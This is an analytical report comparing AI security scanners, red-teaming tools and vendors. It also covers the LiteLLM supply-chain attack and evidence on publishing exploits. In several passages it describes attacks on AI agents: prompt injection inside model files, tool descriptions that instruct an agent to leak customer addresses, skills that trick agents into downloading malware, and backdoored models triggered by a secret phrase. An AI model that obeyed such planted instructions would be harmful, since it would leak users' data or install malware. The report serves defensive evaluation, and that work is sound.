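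| Scanner | Files it could scan | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| Picklescan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

The last two columns exclude files that a scanner could not read. Seven of the malicious files were packaged in a way that none of the three older scanners could read, so picklescan's perfect score means only that it caught every malicious file it could open. ModelScan missed seven malicious files and, judging by the percentages, failed to scan another nine, so it caught 76 of the 92.

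The shop should therefore treat a file that a scanner cannot read as a failed check. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a case in which Hugging Face labelled malicious files "Safe" although none of its scanners supported their format.

False alarms matter more in practice than in the test, because most real model files are harmless. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, then at the false-alarm rate in the table, picklescan would flag about 287 harmless files along with it. Employees who saw that many false alarms would probably start to ignore the scanner's warnings.

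DITTO avoids most false alarms by having a language model judge how the file uses each suspicious function. However, the same researchers built both the scanner and the test. The results also depend on the model used: DITTO made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite but missed 24 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano, all of them demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker could also put a prompt injection in the file to mislead the model. This failed in the researchers' preliminary test, but that is weak evidence that DITTO would withstand a determined attacker.

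### Safer formats, audits and bounties

A blocklist works only if it includes every dangerous function. The safetensors format avoids this problem because its files contain only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged, with no instructions to run. If the model is available in this format, a safetensors file would protect the shop better than a pickle file with a clean scan.

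A restricted loader is a compromise for models that exist only as pickle files. It runs approved operations and blocks the rest, which can also keep harmless models from loading. Qin and colleagues report that one such loader, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models.

Even a safe format can be read by a flawed program. In 2023, Hugging Face, Stability AI and the research group EleutherAI paid the security company Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library. The auditors found no flaw that would let a file run code. They found vague passages in the format's specification, and missing checks that allowed one file to be valid in two formats, so that two programs could read it differently. The developers fixed these problems, and the audit report is public. The audit didn't cover what a model has learned. A model trained to misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase would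 still load normally from a safetensors file.

An audit examines one program for a fixed time, while a bounty programme pays whoever finds a flaw. The security company Protect AI, which also made ModelScan, relaunched huntr in 2023 to pay for flaws in open-source AI software, whereas 0DIN pays for attacks on models' behaviour. A batch of huntr findings from October 2024 contained about three dozen flaws, some of which could let an attacker run code. Protect AI sold security products, so it benefited from worry about such flaws, but maintainers could reproduce the reported flaws themselves. A project may have no reports because no bounty hunters examined it.

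### Servers that supply an agent's tools

An MCP server, such as one that provides the shop's refund function, sends the model a description of each tool and runs the tool's code when the model calls it. Either the description or the code can be malicious. A parcel-tracking tool's description could contain an instruction to include the customer's address with every request, or its code could secretly send a copy of each order to a stranger. The model normally can't see the code, so it has to rely on the description.

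Scanners check different parts of the software. mcp-scan, from Invariant Labs, mainly examines tool descriptions and the ways information could pass between tools. Tencent's A.I.G also reads the configuration and source code. According to *MCPXKIT* (2025), A.I.G compares a server's project with a set of known risks, alternating between reasoning and action, and then writes a report.

*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two scanners, mcp-scan and A.I.G, on 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. mcp-scan caught only four servers, all with poisoned tool descriptions. A.I.G, running on GPT-4o, caught all ten servers that ran malicious code at startup but only four of the ten with poisoned descriptions. Each A.I.G scan took about ten minutes and cost about 50 cents, and the results were unstable.

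The test included no harmless servers, so a scanner that flagged everything would have got a perfect score. But it did show that mcp-scan has to start a server to examine it, so malicious startup code can run before the scan finishes.

With its language model switched off, Cisco's MCP scanner flagged 15.9 per cent of the tampered cases and 16.3 per cent of the harmless ones, according to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026). That is no better than flagging cases at random. In this setting, the scanner searched the tool descriptions for fixed patterns, so it missed reworded injections and attacks that were only in the code.

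A judging model doesn't necessarily solve this. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found that Cisco's judge raised false alarms about tools with legitimate but powerful functions because it read their descriptions rather than their code. Such a judge might well flag the shop's refund tool, which has to be able to pay out money.

A clean scan can also go out of date after a restart, since some servers fetch their code again each time they start. The shop would need to pin the version it scanned and scan each new version before updating.

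### Installable skills

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Skills are popular and easy to publish. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 64,000 on ClawHub, one of the marketplaces for skills.

A skill for filing claims against couriers might tell the shop's assistant to first download a helper program that is actually malware. Of the 703 real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, 86 per cent used a false requirement like this. Legitimate skills often need helper programs too, so a scanner has to check whether the download makes sense for the task.

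The researchers tested 12 tools on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. A program had generated most of the malicious ones, and the researchers kept only those whose attack worked when an agent ran them in an isolated environment. These are four of the results:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Real malicious skills caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 98.2% |
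| A.I.G | 86.6% | 15.5% | 74.0% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 77.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 87.9% |

The last column covers only the 703 real skills, which came from public sources. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, scores very well in that column but poorly overall. Two accounts had uploaded 81 per cent of the real skills, and VirusTotal recognised most of the malware they delivered. But it caught only three of the 33 real skills that stole credentials directly. The generated skills are more varied, but their mix reflects the researchers' list of possible attacks rather than how often criminals use each one. Neither column shows how likely a scanner is to catch the next malicious skill the shop comes across.

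A.I.G caught 99 per cent of the skills with malicious code but only 75 per cent of those whose attack was entirely in the written instructions, the same weakness it had with MCP servers.

Three other groups also tested Cisco's Skill Scanner in 2026. Their work appeared in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), and in *The Devil Wears Markdown* by Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026). The results differ so much that a single detection rate for this scanner means very little:

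| Test | Setting | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | With a language model | 93% | 37% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | No language model; any alert counts | 91% (73 of 80) | 55% (33 of 60) |
| Guo and colleagues | No language model | 36% | 10% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | Setting unclear | 15% (10 of 65) | 0% (0 of 13) |
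| Wang and colleagues | Local checks; only serious alerts count | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Part of the difference comes from the alert threshold. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as flagged after a single alert of any kind, which catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Wang and colleagues counted only alerts of high or critical severity. They also gave the scanner only each skill's main instructions, so it could not detect malicious code in a separate script. The samples differed too. Some of the harmless skills in Truong-Le's test came from a public list that nobody had checked independently, so a few of the alerts counted as false alarms may have been correct.

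Adding a language model to a scanner doesn't always improve its results. When Truong-Le and colleagues switched on the scanner's optional analysis with a small model, it caught five fewer malicious skills and flagged seven more harmless ones. Wang and colleagues found that another scanner, SkillFortify, flagged 50 per cent of the harmless skills but only 25 per cent of the malicious ones.

Running the skill and watching what it does looks more promising. Truong-Le and colleagues built a competing scanner that runs skills in an isolated environment. When its judging model read only the skill's contents, the scanner caught 54 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 harmless ones. When the model also had evidence from the trial run, the scanner caught 63 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five harmless ones. Both versions used the same judging model, so this comparison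 is fairer than the one with Cisco's scanner, which had a much smaller model. But a skill can still run harmlessly during the trial and attack later.

Using several scanners creates a different problem, because their results rarely agree. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills and found 1,629 skills flagged by exactly two scanners and only 33 flagged by all five. The shop would block almost nothing if it required all five scanners to flag a skill, but if it required only one, it would also block every skill that any of them flagged by mistake.

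### How attackers used a scanner to reach LiteLLM

A security scanner is software that attackers can compromise, and it often runs on machines that hold valuable passwords. Trivy is an open-source scanner that many projects run automatically when they build their software. On 19 March 2026, a group known as TeamPCP used one of Trivy's service accounts to publish a malicious version, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). The group also tampered with 75 of the 76 version labels of the component that runs Trivy in other projects' build systems, so a project that asked for an older version by its label could have received the malicious one.

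One project that used Trivy was LiteLLM, a library that lets an application use models from many providers. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the attackers used the Trivy compromise to get a LiteLLM maintainer's publishing credentials. On 24 March they put two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index for Python libraries. Coopersmith's *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (2026) warned a public security mailing list the same day. LiteLLM's statement, quoted in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, said only that the company believed the compromise had started with Trivy.

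LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*), while Snyk says about three hours. Snyk estimates that LiteLLM is downloaded roughly 3.4 million times a day, which would mean about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours. These figures include older versions and repeated automatic installations, so they don't show how many users were affected. LiteLLM said that users of its official Docker image (a ready-made package of the software) were safe because the image specified exact versions of the libraries it needed.

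If the shop had installed the newest LiteLLM for its assistant during that time, the attackers could have stolen the assistant's passwords without sending it a prompt. A garak scan would probably have found nothing wrong, because the assistant could have kept answering customers as before.

Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the campaign against LiteLLM to an attack on KICS, a security scanner from Checkmarx. A later *Security Update* from LiteLLM (2026) describes a malicious version of Mistral's Python library that attackers published in May.

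LiteLLM released a clean version on 30 March through a rebuilt release system with isolated environments and stricter checks, according to its *Security Update* (2026). *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, despite these changes, attackers compromised the company's release system on 21 October and published another version that stole credentials.

The shop can reduce this risk by running its scanners on a machine without real customer data or payment passwords, and by locking every library it uses to an exact version. It could also wait a few days before installing new releases. Waiting would have avoided both malicious versions in March, but it would delay urgent security fixes.

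## How do open tools compare with commercial products?

Commercial products add dashboards, monitoring and support to much the same kind of testing that open tools do for free. It is unclear whether they also find more flaws, because most of the evidence comes from the companies selling them.

Agent Security Index compares ten open tools with six commercial platforms, using facts from the makers' own pages, and by its own account has no laboratory results yet. The online shop can use it to look up what each product costs or who owns it, but not to find out which one would catch the courier notice. Fujitsu's researchers measured detectors, but only those of open scanners. The closest to a direct comparison is Guo and colleagues' test of skill scanners, in which Tencent's free A.I.G caught far more malicious skills than the security company Snyk's Agent Scan but also raised far more false alarms.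 The test covered installable skills, so it is a poor guide to which product is better at attacking a refund assistant.

| Criterion | Open tools | Commercial platforms | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack coverage and freshness | Public attacks, updated at very different speeds | Larger or newer collections, according to vendors | Independent for release dates; otherwise the vendors' own |
| Fit to the application | The owner writes the tests or describes the application | The vendor's staff may help | Vendors' own |
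| Detector quality | Often poor in the versions tested | Not measured in the Index | Independent for some open tools; missing for the six platforms |
| Inspectability | Anyone can read the code | The customer sees what the vendor chooses to show | Follows from the licences |
| Privacy of test data | Can run on the owner's machine | Some vendors sell isolated installations | Vendors' own |
| Reporting | Logs and summary pages | Shared dashboards and compliance reports | Vendors' own |
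| Continuous monitoring | The owner schedules the scans | Part of many paid plans | Vendors' own |
| Support | Help from maintainers and other users | Agreed response times | Independent for open tools; vendors' own for paid plans |
| Price | No licence fee | Usually on request | Published for a few products |

### Attacks, fit and detectors

Vendors often advertise how many attacks their products include. Dreadnode, one of the six platforms, claims more than 70 attack strategies, 600 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scorers. These numbers measure how many combinations a tester could try, but not how many flaws they find. Paid products sometimes include newer attacks, such as the undisclosed ones in 0DIN's managed edition.

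Some of the strongest attacks may not be for sale. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection, and kept it in-house because it worked too well to release. The shop might benefit indirectly by using GPT-5.6, but it can't use GPT-Red to test its own assistant.

Agent Security Index advises buyers to check whether a tool can attack the real application instead of a bare model, cover instructions hidden in documents, web pages and tools, hold a conversation, and run on every release. These are useful checks, but they don't separate free tools from paid ones, since Promptfoo and PyRIT can do much of this. A paid service can provide people to write the refund tests, which might help a shop with one programmer more than another thousand jailbreaks would.

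Researchers could find the errors in garak's detectors because they could read the rules and run other detectors on the same replies. A closed product may have no published error rate only because nobody outside the company has been able to measure it. A buyer can partly solve this problem by asking for every prompt, reply and verdict from a trial scan, then labelling a sample by hand.

The shop could also compare the products itself. It would build a copy of its assistant with ten known flaws, let each product send it the same number of requests, and have someone check the reported breaches without knowing which product reported them. Ten flaws are too few to separate two similar products, but if one found nine and the other found three, the shop would learn more than it could from any feature list.

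### Privacy, monitoring and support

Security tests can expose customers' data, so it matters where the prompts and replies go. Promptfoo says that its evaluations run entirely on the user's machine and that prompts never leave it, but testing a hosted model requires sending prompts to the model's host. The claim is also only about evaluations, and attacks can work differently. *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*, Promptfoo's price page, explains that some red-teaming plugins need a model to write the tests and grade the replies, and that the free edition includes this service up to a monthly limit. The model presumably runs on Promptfoo's servers, in which case a description of the shop's assistant and some of its replies would go there.

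Promptfoo's most expensive edition runs on the customer's own infrastructure and offers "complete data isolation." A company could get similar isolation for free by running garak, with its detectors and models, on its own computers, but someone would have to set this up.

Paid plans are more useful to companies with many applications. Promptfoo's include a central dashboard, alerts, single sign-on, and a record of which flaws the team has repaired. A shop with one assistant could schedule a weekly garak scan and keep the reports in a folder, but a bank with fifty assistants would soon need a better system.

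Several commercial products also block attacks on the live application. Gray Swan sells one product for testing and another for protection, and Enkrypt AI includes filters and a policy engine. Buying both from one company can be convenient, but that company has a reason to look hardest for the flaws its own filter can stop, so a buyer should test the filter with somebody else's scanner.

For open tools, public records give some idea of how quickly users get help:

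| Project | Average time to close an issue | Same, past year only |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | 16 days | 6 days |
| PyRIT | 22 days | 16 days |
| garak | 5 months | 3 months |

An issue is a public report of a bug or a request for a feature. The figures come from Ecosyste.ms, which collected the garak and PyRIT records well before Promptfoo's. They probably make garak look worse than it is. According to ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / NVIDIA / garak issue stats*, garak's creator, Derczynski, opened 262 of its 318 issues from his account, leondz. Many of these may be reminders to himself, so the average is a poor guide to how long other users wait. Commercial vendors promise response times in their contracts, but they don't usually publish how often they meet them.

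### What a scan costs

Suppose the shop sends 10,000 single-message attacks to its assistant. Each attack and each reply is 500 tokens long. The model's host charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. These figures and the hourly wage below are invented.

| Item | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant reads the attacks | 5 million | $10 |
| Assistant writes the replies | 5 million | $50 |
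| Judge reads the attacks and replies | 10 million | $20 |
| Judge writes its verdicts, 50 tokens each | 0.5 million | $5 |
| Total | 20.5 million | $85 |

If an employee who costs $75 an hour spends eight hours preparing the scan and reading the results, staff time adds $600, or 88 per cent of the $685 total.

A realistic scan would often use more tokens. The shop's code adds its instructions, the returns policy and the order history to every email. If these add 3,000 tokens per email, the assistant reads another 30 million tokens, which costs $60. Conversations cost more because the model usually rereads the whole conversation before each reply. With five rounds instead of one, and messages of the same length, the assistant alone would cost $500. An attacker model at the same prices would add about $450, even if it generated no reasoning text.

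Of the six platforms in Agent Security Index, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices. It has a free plan and paid plans at $149 and $1,499 a month, and larger customers negotiate a price. Confident AI's *Pricing that scales* lists the company's cheapest paid plan at $200 a month, but its product is for evaluating AI applications in general.

If the shop subscribed to Enkrypt AI, it would still have to pay for its assistant's replies. Suppose the subscription replaced only the $25 judge. With one scan a month, the $149 plan would pay for itself if it saved about an hour and forty minutes of the employee's time. The $1,499 plan would have to save almost 20 hours, but the whole job takes only eight. The shop might still want that plan for its filters, but the work saved on scanning wouldn't justify the price.

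For larger customers, the cost of running models matters more. A bank that ran this scan on 50 assistants every week would spend $221,000 a year on tokens. These costs also affect how vendors charge. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, argues in *Promptfoo Probe-Based Pricing Model* that it makes sense for Promptfoo to charge by use, because the expensive part of the product is using models to generate attacks and grade replies.

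Promptfoo calls each request to the application a probe, so its "10,000 probes a month" means 10,000 messages. The shop's single-message scan would use up that free monthly allowance. If every message in a conversation counts as a probe, the allowance would cover 2,000 conversations of five rounds.

### How companies earn money from free tools

In the open-core model, the basic program is open source and the company sells additional features or services. Promptfoo's free edition includes all its evaluation features and red teaming up to a monthly limit, and users can run it on their own machines. The company charges for extra requests and for collaboration tools for large teams. Giskard also offers a free library and a commercial platform.

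An open-core company has to give away enough features that programmers don't choose another free tool, but not so many that nobody has a reason to pay. Sacra's *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier* argues that free scanners like garak push Promptfoo to earn its money from team workflows, dashboards and monitoring, since basic scanning alone is hard to sell. If so, the competition is good for a shop that mainly needs basic scanning, because vendors have to keep it cheap.

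Other companies build on tools they don't own. Mozilla's 0DIN put its own interface and paid attacks on top of garak. Red Hat, which sells software based on open-source projects, teaches its readers to test a model with garak in *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026). garak's maintainers say other companies have built products on it but don't name them. When a vendor offers the shop a scanner, it is therefore worth asking which parts are the vendor's own, because a commercial product that runs garak's default detectors will repeat garak's mistakes.

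### How OpenAI came to own Promptfoo

Ian Webster led language-model engineering at Discord, a chat service with about 200 million users, and found that existing security scanners could not test for problems such as prompt injection. He wrote Promptfoo as an open-source project on nights and weekends, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. In 2024 he founded a company around it with Michael D'Angelo, who had led AI work at an identity-verification firm.

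The company raised $5 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others, then $18.4 million in July 2025 in a round led by Insight Partners. The Next Web puts the total at $23.4 million, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) gives $23.6 million without explaining the difference.

OpenAI (2026) announced its purchase of Promptfoo on 9 March 2026, subject to customary closing conditions, and did not disclose the price. It said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that want AI agents to do office work. These agents get access to customer records and internal systems, so they need the kind of testing that Promptfoo sells. By 16 March, Promptfoo was telling users that it had joined OpenAI.

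OpenAI and Promptfoo's founders promised that the tool would remain open source. The Next Web reports that OpenAI promised to keep the current licence, which is MIT. Webster and D'Angelo added in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool would keep supporting models from many providers.

Eight months later, the promises were still being kept. The project published version 0.125.1 on 25 October 2026 under the same MIT licence, and its programmers were still changing the code on 9 November. It also kept working on support for models from outside OpenAI. According to a Russian-language guide to Promptfoo, version 0.123.1 updated the connection to Ollama, a program for running downloaded models on a user's own computer. Snyk's *promptfoo vulnerabilities* rates the project's maintenance as healthy, although 208 proposed changes were waiting for a decision. Eight months is a short time, though,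 and a new owner has good reason to be careful while users are watching.

### How many people use Promptfoo?

The published numbers seem to conflict, partly because articles about the purchase mixed old and new figures:

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 125,000 developers | July 2025 | Users of the open-source tool |
| More than 350,000 developers | March 2026 | Everyone who has ever used it |
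| 130,000 developers | March 2026 | People active each month |
| More than 30 Fortune 500 companies | July 2025 | Companies running the enterprise platform |
| More than 25 per cent of the Fortune 500 | March 2026 | Companies where at least one team relies on Promptfoo |

The Fortune 500 are the largest American companies by revenue, so 25 per cent is at least 125 companies. The later figure probably includes teams that use only the free tool, so the number of paying customers among the Fortune 500 need not have quadrupled in eight months. Similarly, the counts of 125,000 users in 2025 and 130,000 active users in 2026 can't be compared unless they cover periods of the same length.

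All five figures come from the company. Download counts are more independent and also suggest growth. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, showed about 32,000 downloads a week when version 0.112.4 was current. By June 2026, with version 0.121.13, Ecosyste.ms counted about 416,000 in a month, or roughly 97,000 a week. But an automated test system may download the package again on every run, so neither number measures how many people use it.

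### Can a model maker own a neutral tester?

Companies use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with those of its rivals, so OpenAI now owns a test that can affect its own sales. Promptfoo's website listed teams at two of those rivals, Anthropic and Google, among its users. The Next Web points out that developers adopted the tool on the understanding that it belonged to their community rather than to any one vendor.

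OpenAI could benefit without falsifying any results, for example by being slow to add an attack that works mainly on its own models, or by letting support for a rival's newest model fall behind. If attack generation and grading run on its servers, it might also learn about weaknesses in other companies' products. The purchase gives OpenAI the opportunity to do these things, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has done them.

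Promptfoo's defenders can reply that anyone may read and copy its code. If OpenAI removed an embarrassing test, somebody could find the change by comparing two versions. If it changed the licence, the versions already published would remain under the MIT licence, and other programmers could build on them. A public copy on GitHub already contains 8,699 recorded changes from the project's history.

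This is a strong reply to worries about altered or deleted tests, but a weaker one to worries about missing tests. Users can read the code to see which attacks it includes, but not which ones OpenAI knew about and left out. GPT-Red is the clearest example. OpenAI, which owns the public tool, may have good safety reasons for keeping GPT-Red private, but as a result it presumably knows of attacks that the tool's users can't run.

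Promptfoo's licence covers its code but not the free service that writes and grades attacks, so users of a copy would have to pay for models to do this. They would also need new maintainers, because the founders work for OpenAI.

NVIDIA, Microsoft and Tencent also make AI models, so they have a conflict of interest similar to OpenAI's when they publish garak, PyRIT and A.I.G to test such models. The cheapest protection is to run tools from two different owners. For $85, the shop could run a second scan to check whether a model that does well in Promptfoo also does well in garak. The two tools use different attacks and detectors, so different results would not prove bias, but the shop could use them to choose which replies to read.

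### Other purchases

Promptfoo is one of several AI security companies that larger firms have bought or agreed to buy since late 2025:

| Company | Buyer | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| SPLX | Zscaler | 3 November 2025 |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 9 March 2026 |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | 4 August 2026 |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | 3 November 2026 |

Agent Security Index reports that CrowdStrike had signed a purchase agreement but had not completed the deal by 9 November. The table does not list all of the industry's deals, but it includes three of the six commercial platforms in the Index. The Index lists no buyer for Mindgard, Adversa AI or Gray Swan.

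The other three buyers threaten neutrality less than OpenAI does. Zscaler and CrowdStrike sell security products, and Anaconda distributes software for Python programmers, so none of them depends mainly on selling the models that the products test. But a new owner may raise the price or sell the scanner only as part of a larger package. Before signing a one-year contract, the shop should make sure it can export its tests and past results in a format that another tool can read.

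### Who maintains the open tools?

NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Tencent own four of the five open attack tools with the most GitHub stars. In at least three of these four projects, a few people do most of the work:

| Project | Owner | Date of record | Commits | People or bots committing | Share of the most active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | June 2026 | 8,907 | 298 | 33% |
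| PyRIT | Microsoft | About May 2025 | 608 | 75 | 27% |
| garak | NVIDIA | By May 2025 | 1,287 | 28 | 74% |

Promptfoo's development is more concentrated than it looks, because its two founders share most of the work. Together they made 62 per cent of all commits (recorded changes to the code). That rises to about 74 per cent without the seven most active bots, which mostly handle routine jobs such as updating other software.

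Work on PyRIT is spread more widely, but its five most active contributors made 64 per cent of the commits recorded by Ecosyste.ms. The second most active, Roman Lutz, lists Microsoft as his employer on GitHub.

The 74 per cent for garak is calculated from a score on Ecosyste.ms, which doesn't name the person. It is very probably Derczynski, who also opened more of the project's proposed changes than anyone else. However, people without a formal role in the project opened 51 (29 per cent) of the 176 proposed changes in a separate Ecosyste.ms record.

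These records for garak and PyRIT are old, and both projects have grown since. Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak* listed 99 contributors in November 2026, although it may count them differently from the older records. The maintainers accepted 45 proposed changes in the 61 days to 16 November. For Tencent's A.I.G, Trendshift's *Tencent/AI-Infra-Guard* shows fewer contributors (30) but more accepted changes (113) in a similar period. It doesn't show how the work was divided. The project comes from Zhuque Lab, which is part of Tencent's security department, according to the lab's *About Us* page.

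Commit counts are a rough measure, since one commit may fix a typo and another may add a whole family of attacks, but they show that the freedom to copy a project is less valuable than it sounds. If NVIDIA stopped funding garak, the code would still be available, but users would need to replace the few people who know it best.

Corporate ownership also has advantages, because a company can pay people to review contributions and keep up with new models, which is hard to do in one's spare time. A public body can also keep a tool up to date, as the UK AI Security Institute has with Inspect, which had a new release in November 2026. But Inspect could not simply replace garak, because Inspect's users have to supply much of their own attack material.

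## Did publishing conventional hacking tools help attackers or defenders?

Publishing attack code before a fix existed probably helped attackers more than defenders. The evidence on other hacking tools is weaker. It shows that criminals use them, but not how many attacks the tools made possible or prevented.

### From SATAN to offensive security tools

In April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that looked for well-known weaknesses in the computers on a network and explained how to fix them. An attacker could scan someone else's network with it as easily as an administrator could scan his own. Metasploit, which HD Moore started in 2003, supplied ready-made exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in), so users no longer had to write their own.

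By 2019 the argument had broadened to cover "offensive security tools". Some exploit a particular flaw, which a software company can fix. Others help intruders who have already broken in, for example by letting them control the computer remotely or hide from antivirus software, and there may be no single flaw to fix.

Critics of publication mostly argue that it lowers attackers' costs. A gang that could never have written a good remote-control program can download one that a professional spent months on. Skilled attackers save money too, and Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, reports the critics' complaint that releasing free tools gives up a chance to make attackers pay for their own development.

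Supporters reply that skilled attackers already know the techniques, so secrecy mainly keeps defenders ignorant. A public exploit also proves to a reluctant company that a flaw is real. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019) compares the tools to wireless cameras, which can guard a building or spy on people, and blames whoever misuses them. It adds that newcomers learn from the tools and that people can use them to check their own systems. The security researcher Tiffany Rad has argued that restrictions would hurt law-abiding testers, who can't buy equivalent tools on black markets as criminals can.

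Mario Silic asked security practitioners about published hacking tools, and they agreed that attackers can use them to do harm and that defenders benefit from them. Their answers don't establish which effect is larger, and people who use the tools at work see the benefits more often than the victims of attacks do.

### Exploits published before the patch

Suppose the online shop's website runs on a program with a serious flaw, and a researcher publishes an exploit before the program's maker releases a patch (a corrected version). The shop might switch off the affected feature until the patch arrives. Or it might do nothing, since there is no patch to install, while attackers try the exploit on every site they can find.

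Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) and *Volume 7* (2021) compared such cases with ones where the patch came first. Both studies used the CVE list, a public catalogue of known flaws, and records from security devices that detect attacks on a network.

| | Volume 6 | Volume 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | 473 from 2019, all exploited | Almost 60,000 from 2017 to 2020, about 2,200 of them exploited |
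| Period compared | From 3 months before the patch to 12 months after | From 3 months before the patch to 24 months after |
| Shift in exploitation when exploit code came before the patch | 47 days earlier | 98 days earlier |

The shift is an average over the whole period, so it does not mean that the first attack came 47 or 98 days sooner. The researchers plotted the cumulative attacks on each group of flaws. The two curves move further apart over time, so the average gap is larger in a longer study. Suppose the exploit-first group reached 20 per cent of its attacks one month sooner, 40 per cent two months sooner and 60 per cent six months sooner. The average gap would be 1.5 months if the study stopped at 40 per cent, but three months if it continued to 60 per cent. The researchers warned readers not to make much of the difference between 47 and 98 days.

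### Did early exploits speed up repairs?

If early publication forces organisations to make repairs, it might be worth the extra attacks. Volume 7 tested this with repair records from nearly 500 organisations, covering 13 million computers and other devices. The organisations took 112 days to close half of the affected holes when the exploit came before the patch, and 97 days when the patch came first.

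So early exploits didn't get holes closed sooner. The test can't show whether early publication makes software companies release patches faster, though the researchers took the result as evidence that it doesn't. They counted from the day a flaw entered the catalogue, so the 15 extra days may be days when no patch existed. Testing this would mean comparing how long companies took to write patches with and without a public exploit.

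### Did early exploits only make attacks easier to see?

A security device can usually recognise an attack only after someone has written a signature, a pattern to look for. Published exploit code makes signatures easier to write, so perhaps attackers were no faster after early publication and defenders just noticed them sooner.

Volume 6 raised this objection but had no dates for the signatures, which Volume 7 added. The researchers reasoned that if attacks had been going on unseen, detections should jump on the day a signature came into use. They found that 17 per cent of the flaws had at least one recorded attack that day, but less than 0.2 per cent of all recorded exploitation happened then.

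The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems. One day is only about 0.14 per cent of two years, so if the figure counts every recorded attack, attacks occurring at a steady rate since long before the signature would give nearly the same result.

The timing of signatures is much better evidence. Signatures tended to come out later when the exploit preceded the patch, perhaps because the surprise disrupted the usual cooperation between researchers and security companies. Later signatures should make attacks appear to start later, but the recorded attacks came earlier, so faster detection is a poor explanation for the shift.

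### Did the published code cause the attacks?

Among exploited flaws, those with public exploit code had almost 15 times as much recorded exploitation as those without it, across six times as many organisations. Based on Volume 7's percentages, attackers exploited about 20 per cent of the flaws that had public code and under 3 per cent of the others.

Some of this gap would exist even if nobody published anything, because researchers and criminals both like to write exploits for flaws that are easy to use and affect popular software. Among flaws that let attackers run their own code, the gap was nearly 30-fold, up from 15-fold for all flaws, so differences in the type of flaw don't seem to explain it. The study did not make a similar adjustment for the popularity of the software.

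Some attacks also came before the exploit code was public, so publication can't have caused them. This was true of about a fifth of first recorded attacks in volume 6, and in some of those cases somebody may have published the code because attacks had already started. About two-thirds of the exploited flaws in volume 7 had no known public exploit.

"Exploitation" here means attempts recorded by the devices, including attempts against software that the target doesn't have. The devices also record red teams testing their own employers, according to volume 6. If a thousand companies download a new exploit to check their defences, some of those checks will look like attacks. The 15-fold figure is therefore an upper estimate of how many extra break-ins the code caused, which nobody has measured directly.

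Volume 7's claim to have ruled out every other explanation for the 98-day shift is too strong, because it tested only two and volume 6 had warned of further confounding factors. Kenna, which commissioned the studies and supplied the data, also had a commercial interest. It sold software that helps companies decide which flaws to repair first, and a finding that exploit publication is a warning sign suits that business. Cyentia did the analysis, and the conclusion about timing is believable because the repair, signature and exploitation data all support it.

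### A patch is not yet a repair

A researcher who waits for a patch before publishing an exploit can still publish too early. According to volume 6, organisations took about a month after a patch came out to fix half of the vulnerable machines and about five months to fix 80 per cent. An exploit published on the same day as the patch would therefore work against most of those machines.

The right delay between releasing a patch and publishing an exploit depends on the software. Volume 7 found that organisations repaired half the flaws in Google and Microsoft products within about 22 days, partly thanks to automatic updates, but took about 900 days to do the same for Linux and SAP. A 30-day wait would therefore protect most Google and Microsoft users but almost no Linux or SAP users. Both volumes recommend some delay, and volume 7 praises Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws,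 for adding 30 days to its own schedule.

### Which free tools end up in malware?

The Kenna studies cover exploits for specific flaws. Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer studied free tools that help intruders regardless of which flaw they used to get in, to find out which ones appeared in real malware.

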